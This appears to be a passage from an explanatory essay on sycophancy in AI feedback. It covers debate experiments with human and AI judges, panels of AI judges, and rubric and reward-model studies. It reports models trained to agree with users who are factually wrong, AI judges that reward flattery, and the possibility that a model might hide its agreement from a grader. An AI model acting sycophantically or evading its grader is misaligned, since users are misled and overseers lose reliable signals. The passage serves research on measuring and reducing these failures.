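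Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser, though the fall could easily be chance. The debate result is encouraging but not very firm. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so judges would have improved merely by losing faith in their first answer. Its final accuracy comes from about 90 people and is not clearly better than guessing.

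Pooling people's answers into votes weighted by confidence helped further, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after a debate added no further improvement. Keeping only judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but meant discarding nearly three quarters of them. A developer who needs a small set of dependable labels might accept that loss.

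Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, it would mainly correct honest errors. It may also help with inattention, since a rater is unlikely to miss that a fact is disputed when two advisers argue about it. Neither experiment measured what people wanted to be true, so debate's effect on motivated belief is unknown.

Debate also takes longer. A session in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes, compared with just under a minute for an ordinary comparison in the study of professional annotators by He and colleagues. One debated label therefore takes about as much of people's time as a panel of eleven. The panel is a better use of that time when raters have opposite biases, and debate is better when most of them lack the same piece of knowledge.

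### AI judges

AI judges cost much less than human raters and are often better informed on plain questions of fact. Without help, most of the commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

A panel of copies of one model lacks the benefits of a human crowd because the copies share their errors. When the judges were given conflicting beliefs, panels of seven copies were no more accurate than panels of three. During discussion, outnumbered copies gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% against 18% in panels of three). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion made the larger panels more accurate. Those judges also had different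 invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

An AI judge that knows the truth can still reward agreement if its instructions favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write marking rubrics for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. Under the rubric for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

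For each value, the researchers also made a rubric that put the opposite value first. They trained copies of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, each with an AI judge applying one of the rubrics. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference of 2.95 percentage points was small, but it grew throughout training and went the same way for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points.

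A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so the supportive rubrics added only about 2 points. The researchers had also searched for values likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but it gives little idea of how often developers' rubrics do.

Telling the judge that sycophancy is bad may not be enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the document that Anthropic uses to describe how Claude should behave into 329 criteria. Three open models ranked answers using that document, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to each one's rankings as a weighted sum of 89 of the criteria. Sycophancy had a positive weight for Google's Gemma 3, a weight close to zero for Qwen3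 and a negative weight for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the choice of judge matters as well as the instructions.

The researchers could see the weights, so they increased the penalty on sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring answers under the new reward, and trained the models on those. Afterwards, a model's rating of a poem or a mathematical solution depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The same was true of written arguments, which had not been part of the training.

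An advantage of this penalty is that the developer doesn't need to know who is right, as they would if it applied only to false beliefs. The grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and marks it down if the substance differs. But a model that repeats a popular misconception to everyone would pass, because its answer doesn't depend on the user. The researchers also chose among fixed sets of answers, so they could not see whether a model under stronger optimisation would learn to hide its agreement from the grader.

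A developer could fit the same kind of reward model to human choices. People's preferences would still set the weights for clarity, warmth and detail, and the developer would overrule them only on sycophancy.

### Accuracy and differences in values

Selecting raters for accuracy can also select them for their opinions. In the study by Allen and colleagues, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about articles with no political content. A developer who kept only the raters who agreed most with the fact-checkers would end up with a mostly Democratic panel. That would save some labour, but a large enough balanced panel was about as accurate. The mostly Democratic panel would also decide what counts as a fair or tactful answer.

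One way to avoid this is to ask different people the separate questions about truth and preference described earlier. A small panel chosen for its knowledge and given access to sources can judge accuracy, and a much broader group can say which answer they prefer. The data then still reflect the broad group's differences over tone, bluntness and detail.

The developer still has to decide how much accuracy should count relative to everything else. Gaebler and colleagues point out that visible weights make such decisions easier to inspect and revise, but neither a written constitution nor preference data can settle whose values a model should reflect. Some prompts also have no accurate answer. If a user asks whether they were right to skip their brother's wedding, there may be only preferences to go on, including people's preference for being agreed with.
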